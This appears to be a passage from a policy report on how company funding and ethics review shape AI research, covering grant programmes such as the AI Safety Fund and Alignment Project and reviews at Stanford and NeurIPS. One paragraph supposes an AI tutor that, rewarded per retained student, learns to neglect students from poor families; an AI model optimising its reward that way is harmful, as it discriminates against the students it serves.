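Evidence that the research changed Amazon's products is thin. In the one example of adoption that Brookings gives, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute learned that Amazon's cloud computing business had added a fairness measure she and her co-authors advocated to one of its services. Many companies develop their AI on Amazon's cloud, so a measure available there can spread quickly. However, Brookings does not say that the programme paid for Wachter's work, and only American institutions could apply for its grants. Amazon might therefore have adopted the measure even if it had spent nothing on the NSF programme, just as other companies could use the programme's open-source code without funding it.

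The funding was also modest. Brookings estimates that NSF contributed about $3.3 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of the $868 million that the agency requested for AI in 2021. That request included many uses of AI in other sciences. Brookings roughly estimates that $100 million to $150 million of it was for research on AI itself. NSF's contribution was 2 to 3 per cent of that amount, about half the proportion that genome research reserves for ethical, legal and social questions.

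The programme made its last awards in 2022. In 2021, Todd Leen, one of its directors, told Brookings that NSF was "not walking away from these important research issues" and that its general computer science programmes would take them over. Brookings warned that fairness would then have no clear budget line and no consolidated reporting, and suggested reserving $5 million to $10 million a year for it. Without such a line, outsiders can only tell whether NSF now spends more or less on fairness by searching individual grants and deciding which ones count. In 2023 NSF started a $20 million programme on a different subject, the safety of systems that learn from data, with money from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that had no AI products to sell.

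### Facebook's gift to Munich

In January 2019 Facebook promised $7.5 million over five years for an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich. Benkler cited it, along with an AI ethics board that Google had already abandoned, as an example of companies trying to influence the debate.

The institute belongs to a university, but Facebook chose it directly instead of giving the money to an independent body to distribute. Once the donor has chosen a recipient, a gift can leave researchers with more freedom than the NSF programme did. Usually the recipients decide what to study, the university keeps the results, and the donor gets no patent licence and no reports on particular projects. The researchers' freedom still depends heavily on the gift agreement, especially on whether the donor can withhold a later instalment.

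The institute also started with one large donor. A director who hopes for a second gift has a reason to avoid studies that would annoy that donor, even if the agreement guarantees complete freedom. That risk is a reason to look for other funding early, but it does not show that anyone in Munich avoided a subject. The five years that Facebook promised to support have now passed.

### The AI Safety Fund

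Several companies can pool their money so that researchers do not depend on any one of them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did this in October 2023 with the AI Safety Fund, which has raised more than $10 million. They are the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety research. Three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn also contributed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

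At first the fund had an outside manager. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, describes the non-profit Meridian Institute as the "independent administrator". In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum began to manage the fund directly. The companies gained this control because Meridian closed and they did not replace it with another independent manager.

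The fund invited proposals for its second round in late 2024, under Meridian, and announced the grants after this change. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who had received more than $5 million between them. It mentions a "rigorous review process" but does not identify the reviewers or state whether they finished before Meridian left. Four of the recipients are universities: the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto. The others include non-profit groups and small companies.

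Some of the research is work that an AI company would want anyway. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio of whether AI models could help malicious people do dangerous work with viruses. Developers need such tests to decide what safeguards a model requires before release.

Other grants went to topics that companies had neglected, such as the risks of several AI systems interacting, on which Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers. Two of the fund's 11 grants are for this subject, one on overseeing networks of AI agents and one on how penalties might regulate their behaviour. The developers whose papers Delaney and colleagues counted, or their parent companies, all paid into the fund. This suggests that companies will pay through a common fund for research they do little of themselves, though they may have taken up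 the subject internally since 2024.

The Forum plans to spend the rest of the money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". That could be a sensible use of a small balance, but an association of AI companies will decide which bottlenecks are urgent.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. Its research questions are how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Researchers anywhere could apply.

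By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also supported the project, as did foundations and public agencies from Britain, Canada and Australia. The first 60 grants went to projects in eight countries. OpenAI said it wanted to support ideas that researchers could pursue outside the leading AI companies, since no single organisation could ensure that advanced AI is safe.

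Applicants first sent in a short proposal, and those who got through spent four weeks improving it with an expert assigned by the institute. A panel that did not include these experts then assessed the final version for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* adds that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", which Amazon had no right to do in the NSF programme.

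OpenAI said its contribution would not influence the choice of projects, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. A funder can choose not to use a right that the rules give it, but a rule like NSF's would have made the assurance unnecessary. The project's seven-member advisory board also includes a research scientist at Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, whom the government lists as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The people who know most about alignment often work with the companies, so excluding all of them would leave the board with less expertise. Publishing who scored which applications would address part of the concern about company influence.

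The institute belongs to the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is itself a demanding funder. Under its standard agreement for projects it funds directly, DSIT reviews each grant every month and normally pays only after the researchers have done the work and covered the cost. It can end a grant for convenience at 30 working days' notice, compared with three months under its general terms. The other funders may use different agreements, so two teams in the same programme may have different rights.

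Projects could also be very short. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) recommends four to six months for projects that the institute funds directly and six to 24 months for the programme in general. A university can hardly recruit a doctoral student for such a short project. A researcher with a six-month grant must start looking for the next one almost at once, perhaps from the same funders.

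In February 2026 the government announced that a second round would open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute now states on the home page of *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is "unlikely", although it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason there for the change.

### The four arrangements compared

The Munich column shows what is usual for a gift, since the six questions depend on the agreement between Facebook and the university.

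| | NSF and Amazon | Munich institute | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the call? | NSF, in both partners' names | No call; the institute plans its own work | The fund's manager: Meridian at first, now the companies' association | The UK AI Security Institute |
| Who selects projects? | NSF alone | The institute, after Facebook chose the university | The manager, through a review whose members it has not named | A panel, though each funder may also score applications |
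| Who owns the results? | The researchers; Amazon and NSF get a free licence | Usually the university | Not stated in the fund's announcements | Depends on each funder's agreement |
| Who can block publication? | Neither partner; researchers may wait for a patent application | Usually nobody | Not stated in the fund's announcements | Depends on each funder's agreement |
| Who can stop payment? | NSF and Amazon, each for its own share | Depends on the gift agreement | Probably the manager | DSIT at 30 working days' notice for its own grants; other funders on their own terms |
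| Who sees unpublished work? | NSF; Amazon should receive only public information | Usually nobody outside the institute | Not stated in the fund's announcements | The institute, through monthly reports on government-funded projects |
| Money | About $20 million, half from each partner | $7.5 million over five years | More than $10 million | More than £27 million |
| Awards | 34 projects | One institute | Two rounds; more than $5 million to 11 recipients in the second | More than 60 projects, each with £50,000 to £1 million |
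| Position in 2026 | Ended; last awards in 2022 | Facebook's original five years are over | Spending what remains on narrow projects | Closed, with no similar round likely in 2026 |

NSF's programme was the strictest about selection and the most open about its terms. The AI Safety Fund has moved closer to its corporate donors since it began, so a fund that is independent at launch may not be three years later. Funders could guard against this by naming a replacement manager in the founding agreement.

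### The choice of topic and the decision to renew

Independent selection protects individual researchers. Amazon could not punish critics of Rekognition by rejecting their applications, and critics did not need to soften their applications to please the company. This protection is valuable because many academics in the field hope to work with the same few companies.

Independent distribution does much less to protect the choice of research topics. Even a fully independent panel cannot choose a study of junior lawyers if the call is for new algorithms. The three programmes that invited proposals sought fairer algorithms, tests of dangerous capabilities, and methods to keep AI under control. All of this work is useful to the public, and the market tends to neglect the more fundamental research on alignment, but the companies that paid for the work also need it. None of the three programmes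 focused mainly on how AI affects wages, training or the distribution of wealth. Findings on those topics might damage a company's reputation without helping it to improve a product.

A public body that distributes company money can write the call for proposals itself and include subjects the company would not have suggested. The company may then decline to pay, so an agency that wants the money has a reason to propose subjects both sides like. This negotiation takes place before the call is published, when outsiders have nothing to criticise. If the agency published its first draft with the changes the company requested, outsiders could see which subjects had been removed.

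A company can have influence without interfering in any grant, because it decides whether to renew the funding. Amazon committed to three years, after which it could leave without breaking a promise or objecting to any result. Public money can stop too, as it did when US federal agencies cancelled grants in 2025. But the minimum share that Congress set for research on the ethics of genomics was harder to withdraw than a company's funding, because removing it required a change in the law.

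A company could give up this influence by paying enough for several rounds of grants upfront, into a fund from which it cannot take the money back. It would make sense to start with research on societal impact, because companies have the least commercial reason to renew that funding. Thomson Reuters, for example, could give a British research council enough money for ten years of studies on how AI affects the legal profession. Economists and sociologists could then lead the projects without needing the company's approval.

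Successful applicants would still need the company's records of which law firms use its products and for which tasks. The gift would therefore have to come with a separate agreement giving them access to those records on fixed terms, whatever they planned to study.

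## Ethics review as a condition of funding or publication

Before awarding a grant or accepting a paper, funders, journals and conferences can require researchers to explain how their work might harm people and what they will do about it. This requirement applies to every applicant, including those who would never invite an embedded researcher into their laboratory, but it also gives applicants a reason to write whatever will satisfy the reviewers.

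### What human-subjects review leaves out

American universities already have institutional review boards, which examine research on human subjects. The system grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. A board checks, for example, that researchers get participants' consent and keep participants' data safe.

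Institutional review boards do not assess how a study might affect people other than its participants. Under the US federal rule, which Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* quotes, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Many AI projects never reach a board because they study an algorithm rather than people.

Suppose a team builds software that predicts which employees are about to resign. A review board will protect any employees the team interviews, but it may decline to review the project if the team uses only anonymous records. Either way, the board will not consider what employers might do to the employees the software flags.

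### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Four Stanford professors set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to fill this gap. According to Stanford University's *Q&A*, the idea came from an email about a rejected grant application. In it, the philosopher Debra Satz remarked that review boards considered risks to human subjects but not to human society. The university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) agreed to withhold its grants until applicants had completed the new review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works:

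1. Applicants attach a statement, usually of about a page, to their proposal. The first part covers risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. The second part sets out principles for reducing those risks and explains how the project's design applies them.
2. HAI judges the scientific merit of all the proposals and forwards only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two members of an interdisciplinary panel read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, though applicants do not see the score. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying cases.
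4. The panel clears some proposals immediately and asks the other applicants to respond. They reply in writing, sometimes after talking to one of the panel's chairs, and commit to particular measures.
5. The panel makes its recommendation and HAI releases the money. The panel can advise against funding a project, but HAI makes the final decision.

The panel added the second part of the statement after seeing that early applicants often used the first part to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. This made the project look safer without changing it.

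In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six of the large ones and ten of the 35 smaller "seed" grants, or 39 per cent of the total. Three of the seed projects went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported every proposal, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the researchers with seed grants. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, and 58 per cent said it had influenced the design of their project. The published percentages are consistent with 15 of 26 respondents reporting an influence, a sample so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 37 to 77 per cent.

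However, "influenced" can describe a very small effect. In interviews with 16 of the researchers, only four could name a concrete change they had made. One engineer studying how buildings affect well-being had decided to make privacy the leading research question. Another six were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Five saw no effect, and one had already collected the data the panel was asking about.

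A quarter is therefore a safer estimate than 58 per cent for the share of projects that identifiably changed, though most of the interviewees' projects had passed without being sent back. The study had no comparison group, and a few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The review's founders also wrote the study, although they had outsiders conduct the interviews.

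The panel raised new risks for 26 of the 35 seed projects but suggested specific remedies for only six. Several researchers asked for more guidance, and one in medicine complained that the panel had not helped to decide whether a project's benefits outweighed its harms.

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a submission to the National Science Foundation from people who run the review. Bias came up in 80 per cent of HAI projects and deliberate misuse in 61 per cent. The submission has no newer figure for the share of projects that changed, but it describes a case in which researchers did more than the panel required. They were building an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, which someone could also use to design a poison. They promised to publicise the intended uses and monitor what users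 did. The panel encouraged them to go further, so they consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They returned to the panel voluntarily, which led the ESR to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

### An AI tutor before and after review

One of the large proposals in the first year came from six Stanford academics in computer science, education and psychology who wanted to build AI tutors and test them online and in schools. Bernstein and colleagues report what the panel asked and how the team replied.

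| Concern | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Schools might use the tutor to replace teachers | The tutor would help teachers do more, and would teach alone only where no human was available | The design assumes that a teacher is in the room |
| The data might come mainly from students who already do well | The panel could not tell whether students from different backgrounds would be included | A specialist in inclusive education leads this work, and the team tests the tutor on diverse groups |
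| The tutor might neglect students who are likely to drop out | The panel asked how the team would prevent this | The team treats it as a research question and consults experts on educational equity |

The third concern arises from the way such systems learn. Suppose that one hour of tutoring per student would keep 10 of every 100 wavering students from well-off families on a course, but only 5 of every 100 from poor families. A tutor that earns a reward for each student who stays will learn to spend all its hours on the first group. Its overall results will look good, even though it discriminates in a way nobody programmed. To prevent this, the team could guarantee each group a minimum number of hours or give a larger reward for keeping a student from a poor family.

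In its reply, the team chose neither remedy. Treating the problem as a research question was reasonable because the project had barely begun, but a promise to consult experts does not change the reward. The commitment to test the tutor on diverse groups is firmer, because the results would show whether it worked less well for some of them.

The answer about teachers changed the tutor's design, and anyone could check the change in the finished product. The change may also have a drawback, because the original plan allowed for students without a teacher, who might have gained the most from a tutor that could work on its own.

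### Cyber Valley's advisory board

The Stanford panel reviews grants from a university institute. Cyber Valley, a research consortium in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, applies a similar idea to research funded by companies. It dates from 2016 and includes the state government, the universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen, the Max Planck Society (a publicly funded research organisation) and companies such as Amazon and Bosch. The companies pay into a research fund, and researchers at the universities and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems submit proposals to it.

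Cyber Valley's *Public Advisory Board* describes an independent committee that discusses the possible consequences of these proposals for society and the "implicit assumptions underlying the research". The state's science minister appointed the members, who come from a range of disciplines. The companies therefore did not choose the members, but the state is also a partner in the consortium.

Examining a project's assumptions as well as its risks could lead the board to question what the researchers chose to study. One of the Stanford seed grants, for example, was for a noninvasive way to sense stress at work. Board members considering risks might ask who will see the readings, and if they also examined assumptions, they might ask why the project measures employees' stress and not the workload that causes it.

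The board can only advise, however. It has "neither the mandate nor the authority" to prevent research, and usually does not want to. Individual researchers remain responsible for their work, and the board acts as an intermediary if their interests conflict with their responsibilities to society. It also offers to help young researchers with their proposals.

Researchers may be more willing to discuss their doubts because the board cannot punish them for it. But in its description of the board, Cyber Valley does not report how many proposals the board has reviewed, how many researchers revised theirs or whether anyone ignored its advice, so it is hard to judge whether the board has changed any research.

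The board also could not have satisfied the consortium's strongest opponents, because it reviews individual proposals and they objected to the consortium itself. Students and residents in Tübingen began protesting against Cyber Valley in 2018 because they opposed company influence on public research and feared military uses.

### NeurIPS impact statements

Conferences can also set ethical conditions for publication. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement on its possible consequences for society, "both positive and negative". Researchers could write that this did not apply if their work was very theoretical. The organisers would not reject a paper because of its statement alone, but reviewers could flag ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports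 that 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10 per cent of papers opted out, including a quarter of those on theory. Statements contained an average of 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative", although Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure.

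About a third of the papers had authors from both companies and universities. Of these joint papers, 9 per cent opted out, compared with 11 per cent of purely academic papers and 7 per cent of purely corporate ones. Working with a company evidently made little difference to whether authors wrote a statement, though these figures do not measure how frank the authors were.

Authors also tended to choose familiar subjects. In a sample of 300 statements that Ashurst and colleagues cite, 24 per cent dealt with bias and 19 per cent with privacy, but only 6 per cent with labour. Some authors took the task seriously. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis.

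Most authors had little reason to put such effort into their broader impact statements. In a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact*, more than 75 per cent of those who had submitted papers believed that reviewers ignored the statements. Almost 90 per cent found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. Just under half of the authors surveyed spent less than an hour on theirs.

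The conference replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. The checklist asked authors whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society, and also asked about matters such as limitations and code. Authors could answer "no" without risking rejection for it. The programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), praised the 2020 experiment in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, but explained that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss effects on society. They also hoped that a checklist would prompt authors to think about responsible research earlier, while they were writing.

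A drawback of the change was that from 2021 any discussion of harm counted towards the page limit, whereas the 2020 statement had not. The chairs allowed an extra page, but authors could fill it with more results instead.

Ethics review continued alongside the checklist, and its first full year showed how much the review depends on who reads a paper. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs accepted eight papers on ethical conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds. As an experiment, they also sent 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22. Only three papers were flagged by both, a small overlap but more than the one or so expected by chance.

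The checklist is still compulsory in 2026. NeurIPS (2026) does not require a separate section on broader impacts, but authors should consider potential harm and may discuss it anywhere within the page limit. Ethics reviewers can comment on flagged papers but cannot reject them. In extreme cases, the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, however good the science. The conference also refuses research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal. If a paper is accepted, its authors must disclose who funded the work, including any donated computing, so readers can at least see when a company has paid for it.

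### Timing, sanctions and evidence

| | When does review happen? | What can reviewers do? | What is known about its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's ESR | After the funder has chosen a project but before it releases the money | Delay the grant or advise against it | 58% of surveyed researchers reported an influence on design; 4 of 16 interviewees named a change |
| Cyber Valley's board | When researchers submit a proposal | Give advice | Its public description reports no results |
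| NeurIPS statement, 2020 | After the research is finished | Flag a paper, which the conference could then reject | Analysts have studied the statements, but not whether the research changed |
| NeurIPS checklist and ethics review, 2026 | After the research is finished | Comment; the chairs can reject a paper in extreme cases | In 2021, eight conditional acceptances and one rejection on ethical grounds |

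A conference has the harshest sanction, since a rejected paper can set back a career, but it can impose it only after researchers have made most of their choices. At that point, reviewers can ask for another experiment or a different dataset, though hardly for a different research question. Stanford's sanction is milder, but every applicant faces it while the study design can still change.

Early review achieves little without the exchange that follows. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the risks of their projects, including risks to society. Most applicants wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety and did not mention future effects on society. Some said afterwards that they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who did consider larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines,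 which is roughly what the Stanford panel provides.

### Changed projects or better statements

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers mean what they write by looking at what they did once reviewers had no more power over them. They studied ICLR, another leading AI conference, which publishes all its submissions and reviews. They found 446 papers that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds, that ICLR had then rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and that later appeared elsewhere. They compared the ICLR version of each paper with the later one.

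In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing relevant to the concern. In another 153 they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases (17 per cent), for example by removing personal identifiers, adding a safety test or restricting access to data. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

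This is good evidence that some researchers learn to write acceptable replies, but 17 per cent may be too low an estimate of the effect of review, because some flags are mistaken. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers saw no ethical problem in about a third of the flagged papers that had two ethics reviews. If the same was true at ICLR, up to a quarter of authors who received a valid concern could have changed their research in response. The study also leaves out papers that ICLR accepted and projects that authors abandoned. But some of the 76 might have changed their methods anyway.

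ICLR's reviewers see finished work, so the result does not apply directly to Stanford, where researchers can still change their plans easily. But the same temptation exists there. One engineer told Bernstein and colleagues that the team had spent two hours imagining bad uses of its technology because it did not want to look foolish in front of the panel. That is a good reason to think about harm, but another engineer felt, after several rounds of questions, that the panel "just wanted us to have a response".

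The stress-sensing project shows that a review can improve a team's wording and change little else. In its first statement, the team named oppressive employers as a risk but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the team explained how it would protect the study's data but did not address what an employer might do with a commercial version. The panel accepted a promise to explain the system's privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. This might influence other engineers, but it would not stop an employer from buying the sensor and using it to decide whom to dismiss.

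Researchers asked for more guidance, and after the first year Stanford added a list of common risks and sample remedies to its instructions. The list helps applicants who have never thought about misuse, but busy applicants can simply copy from it. One social scientist asked for more structure but worried that the statements would become "template-y".

Checking whether researchers kept their commitments would distinguish the two kinds of applicant. This is possible at Stanford because the written replies record each commitment before the work begins. Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask for updates in researchers' annual grant reports, but Stanford HAI's 2024 submission does not say how many commitments were kept. An auditor could take 50 finished projects and look for the promised test, dataset or safeguard. A high rate of kept commitments would not prove that the review caused them,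 since some researchers would have taken the same precautions anyway, but a low rate would show that the statements had little effect on the research.

A joint laboratory that copied Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) would have to decide which funding the panel could withhold. Some of the researchers whom Bernstein and colleagues interviewed feared that a panel with the power to reject proposals would block important research. Bernstein and colleagues reply that the ESR does not threaten academic freedom, because researchers can look for funding elsewhere. In a company-funded laboratory, however, the same company could fund a rejected project outside the joint programme. The contract could prohibit this for work that uses the laboratory's staff or data.

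Even a panel with that power would review only the proposals researchers chose to submit, so it could not fill a gap in the research agenda.

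## How company funding can shape which questions are studied

Researchers seldom write proposals that nobody will pay for, so funders affect a research agenda before any ethics panel meets. Critics of company money often treat its effects as one problem, but there are three:

- influence on results, when a study reaches a conclusion that suits the funder;
- influence on questions, when every study may be honest but some subjects get many studies and others almost none;
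- influence on who stays, when people whose work attracts company money build careers and others leave the field.

Company funding can shape research, including its results, without any instruction from the funder. In drug trials, for example, the results depend on what the drug is compared with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview which found that most company-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. These trials may have been competent, but they could not show that a rival's drug worked better.

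Company funding can influence which questions are studied before research begins. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* describes outside funding as a "feasibility filter", because projects that do not fit the main funders' priorities are less likely to start. This can happen without anyone rejecting a project, so there is no refusal to complain about.

Funding can also shape a field more slowly, by influencing which researchers stay. Suppose that 50 researchers in a field study technical fairness and 50 study AI's effect on wages. If 5 per cent of the fairness researchers and 10 per cent of the wage researchers run out of grants and leave each year, about 30 fairness researchers and 17 wage researchers will remain after ten years. The wage researchers' share of the field will have fallen from half to 37 per cent, although nobody has changed a finding or a subject.

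### Evidence from health research

The best evidence comes from health, where different sponsors have funded many studies of similar questions and lawsuits have forced companies to release internal documents. This evidence is strongest on the link between sponsorship and studies' results. In the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the record of an American workshop, Lisa Bero of the University of Colorado describes a comparison of reviews of second-hand smoke. The odds that a review would find the smoke harmless were almost 90 times higher if the tobacco industry had sponsored it. Neither the year of publication nor peer review explained the difference.

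In 2018 Alice Fabbri, Bero and two colleagues published the main review of how company funding influences research questions, in the *American Journal of Public Health*. They searched three databases for work up to September 2017, checked reference lists and asked experts to identify missing studies. They included studies of any design from any field, but excluded opinion pieces and studies that dealt only with methods, results or conclusions. This left 36 articles.

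Nineteen of these studies compared research topics by sponsor and found that companies tend to favour work on things they can sell. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) gives Fabbri's example of food companies, which typically pay for research on single nutrients rather than whole diets. A company can add a nutrient to a product and advertise it, which it cannot do with a whole diet.

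Seven articles analysed internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. Companies in these industries set out to build research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them in court, and they spread those agendas through conferences and committees. The other ten articles were surveys and interviews, in which researchers generally knew that sponsors could affect their priorities but disagreed about whether this was acceptable. Those who took company money tended to mind less.

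Obesity research shows how company funding can affect what people learn even if every study is sound. Fabbri and colleagues also examined projects sponsored by food companies, though Coca-Cola was one of only two funders that published enough detail. About 40 per cent of the projects concerned physical activity and 10 per cent concerned highly processed food. The studies may well be correct, but an official who reads them will learn much more about exercise than about soft drinks. Bero calls this "distracting research". Her other example is an indoor air research centre funded by five tobacco companies. It paid for studies of carpet fumes and of whether office plants improve the air.

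The review's comparison of topics by sponsor cannot show that funding led any scientist to change subject, because companies may choose scientists who already work on topics they favour. The internal documents show intent, but they come from industries with unusually strong reasons to distract people. An extra study of exercise also displaces a study of sugar only if it takes up the time of someone who would have done the sugar study. The review shows that companies' priorities differ from those of public health and that some companies tried to redirect whole fields, but it does not establish how many studies were never done as a result.

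### Studies that found little distortion

Economists who study universities call this worry the "skewing problem", according to *Scientific yield from collaboration with industry*, and several have looked for it but not found it. Van Looy, Callaert and Debackere compared academics at the University of Leuven in Belgium who had patented inventions with colleagues in similar fields who had not. The inventors published significantly more, and their research had not shifted towards industry's needs. Penn State's *Industry-sponsored academic research promotes innovation, study finds* reports on more than 12,000 inventions from the University of California over two decades. Those with company sponsors were no less accessible or useful to others than those with public or charitable funding. The researchers warned against relaxing oversight of company funding because of these findings, especially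 for product trials.

*Scientist's Industry Engagement and the Research Agenda* (Blandinières and Pellens, 2021) found a small effect in a German survey of 1,331 professors of science, engineering and medicine. When industry supplied ten percentage points more of a professor's funding, the probability of choosing topics for their practical use to others was 4 per cent higher. Professors with more industry money were also less likely to choose a topic because it mattered to other scientists, but 85 per cent of the whole sample chose topics for that reason, including most of those who cared about practical use. The analysis left out the social sciences and humanities, so it provides no evidence about sociologists who join company-funded AI laboratories.

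*What, Me Worry?* (2021), by the philosopher Bennett Holman, suggests why scholars disagree so much about working with companies. Specialists in research policy count papers and rank journals, and by these measures it usually looks beneficial. Philosophers of science start from scandals, such as tobacco research or misleading drug trials, and hardly ever examine a successful collaboration. Holman compared a long review article from each discipline and found that they had no cited works in common, although each cited more than 100.

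The two literatures can be reconciled. A professor can publish more papers, in better journals, on a subject that happens to suit a sponsor. Counts of papers would then rise, but they would not show which subjects the professor gave up.

Surveys can also miss influences that researchers do not notice. Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues (2021), in *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, tried to avoid this problem by analysing 95,415 papers from 30 leading medical journals. Around 15 per cent of the most frequent terms concerned cancer and 8 per cent heart disease, but 1 per cent or less concerned infectious organisms or the environment. Large drug companies were among the most connected institutions in the network of co-authors, and their direct links to others rose from 15 in 1999–2008 to 32 in 2009–2018. Testoni and colleagues infer that companies help to set the agenda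 even for academics who have no dealings with them. That is possible, but the study did not examine who funded the papers, and public funders and patients also care a great deal about cancer.

### The comparison with tobacco companies

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, the best-known version of this argument in AI, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compare large technology companies with the tobacco industry. That industry began funding research on a large scale after scientists linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s. By 1986 its Council for Tobacco Research had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Many of the papers were good science, but most of the money funded work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who awarded it, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive.

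Abdalla and Abdalla identify four aims behind tobacco funding and look for something similar in technology.

| Aim | Tobacco companies | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Look socially responsible | Their lawyers showed jurors a list of the universities they had supported | Google publicised the number of its papers on responsible AI |
| Influence universities and their events | Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a law conference in Toronto after students helped to bring charges against a retailer | Several companies sponsor the leading AI conferences at the highest level |
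| Influence scientists' questions | They paid for studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds | Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" |
| Find helpful academics | Philip Morris looked for European scientists who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke | Google's Eric Schmidt cited a Google-funded paper to Congress without mentioning the funding |

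The technology examples are milder, because they involve sponsoring a conference rather than punishing one, and because Google gave its instruction to its employees, not to professors. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they cannot prove intent, since no lawsuit has produced the kind of documents that exposed the tobacco companies, but they argue that money changes research whatever the funder intends. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla said that the companies were not "evil per se" but worked within a system that rewards profit.

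They also collected data on computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. The table covers the professors whose funding they could determine. "Any tie" also counts company money for a doctorate or postdoctoral post, and any past job at a company, including internships and consulting.

| Professors | Direct company funding at some time | Any tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
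| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| With at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

These figures leave out 16 professors who had written on AI ethics but did not publish enough about their funding. Depending on what those 16 received, the true share with direct funding lies between 39 and 71 per cent. That share is also no higher in the ethics group than among AI researchers in general, so the companies may not have singled out people who study ethics. The figures count a small award the same as a large one, and they count a student internship as a tie even decades later. They cover only four computer science departments, which are among the richest in the world. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, a post from a university centre for technology policy, nevertheless uses the second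 column to state that 84 per cent of computer science professors "receive at least some industry funding".

The analogy holds best for the conflict of interest, because companies in both industries paid people who studied the harm their products might do. Peer review did not solve this problem in medicine. Google itself has treated funding as a reason to doubt a group's work. When the Campaign for Accountability, a pressure group, listed 329 policy papers with some Google funding, Google dismissed the group's work because Oracle, a rival, funded it.

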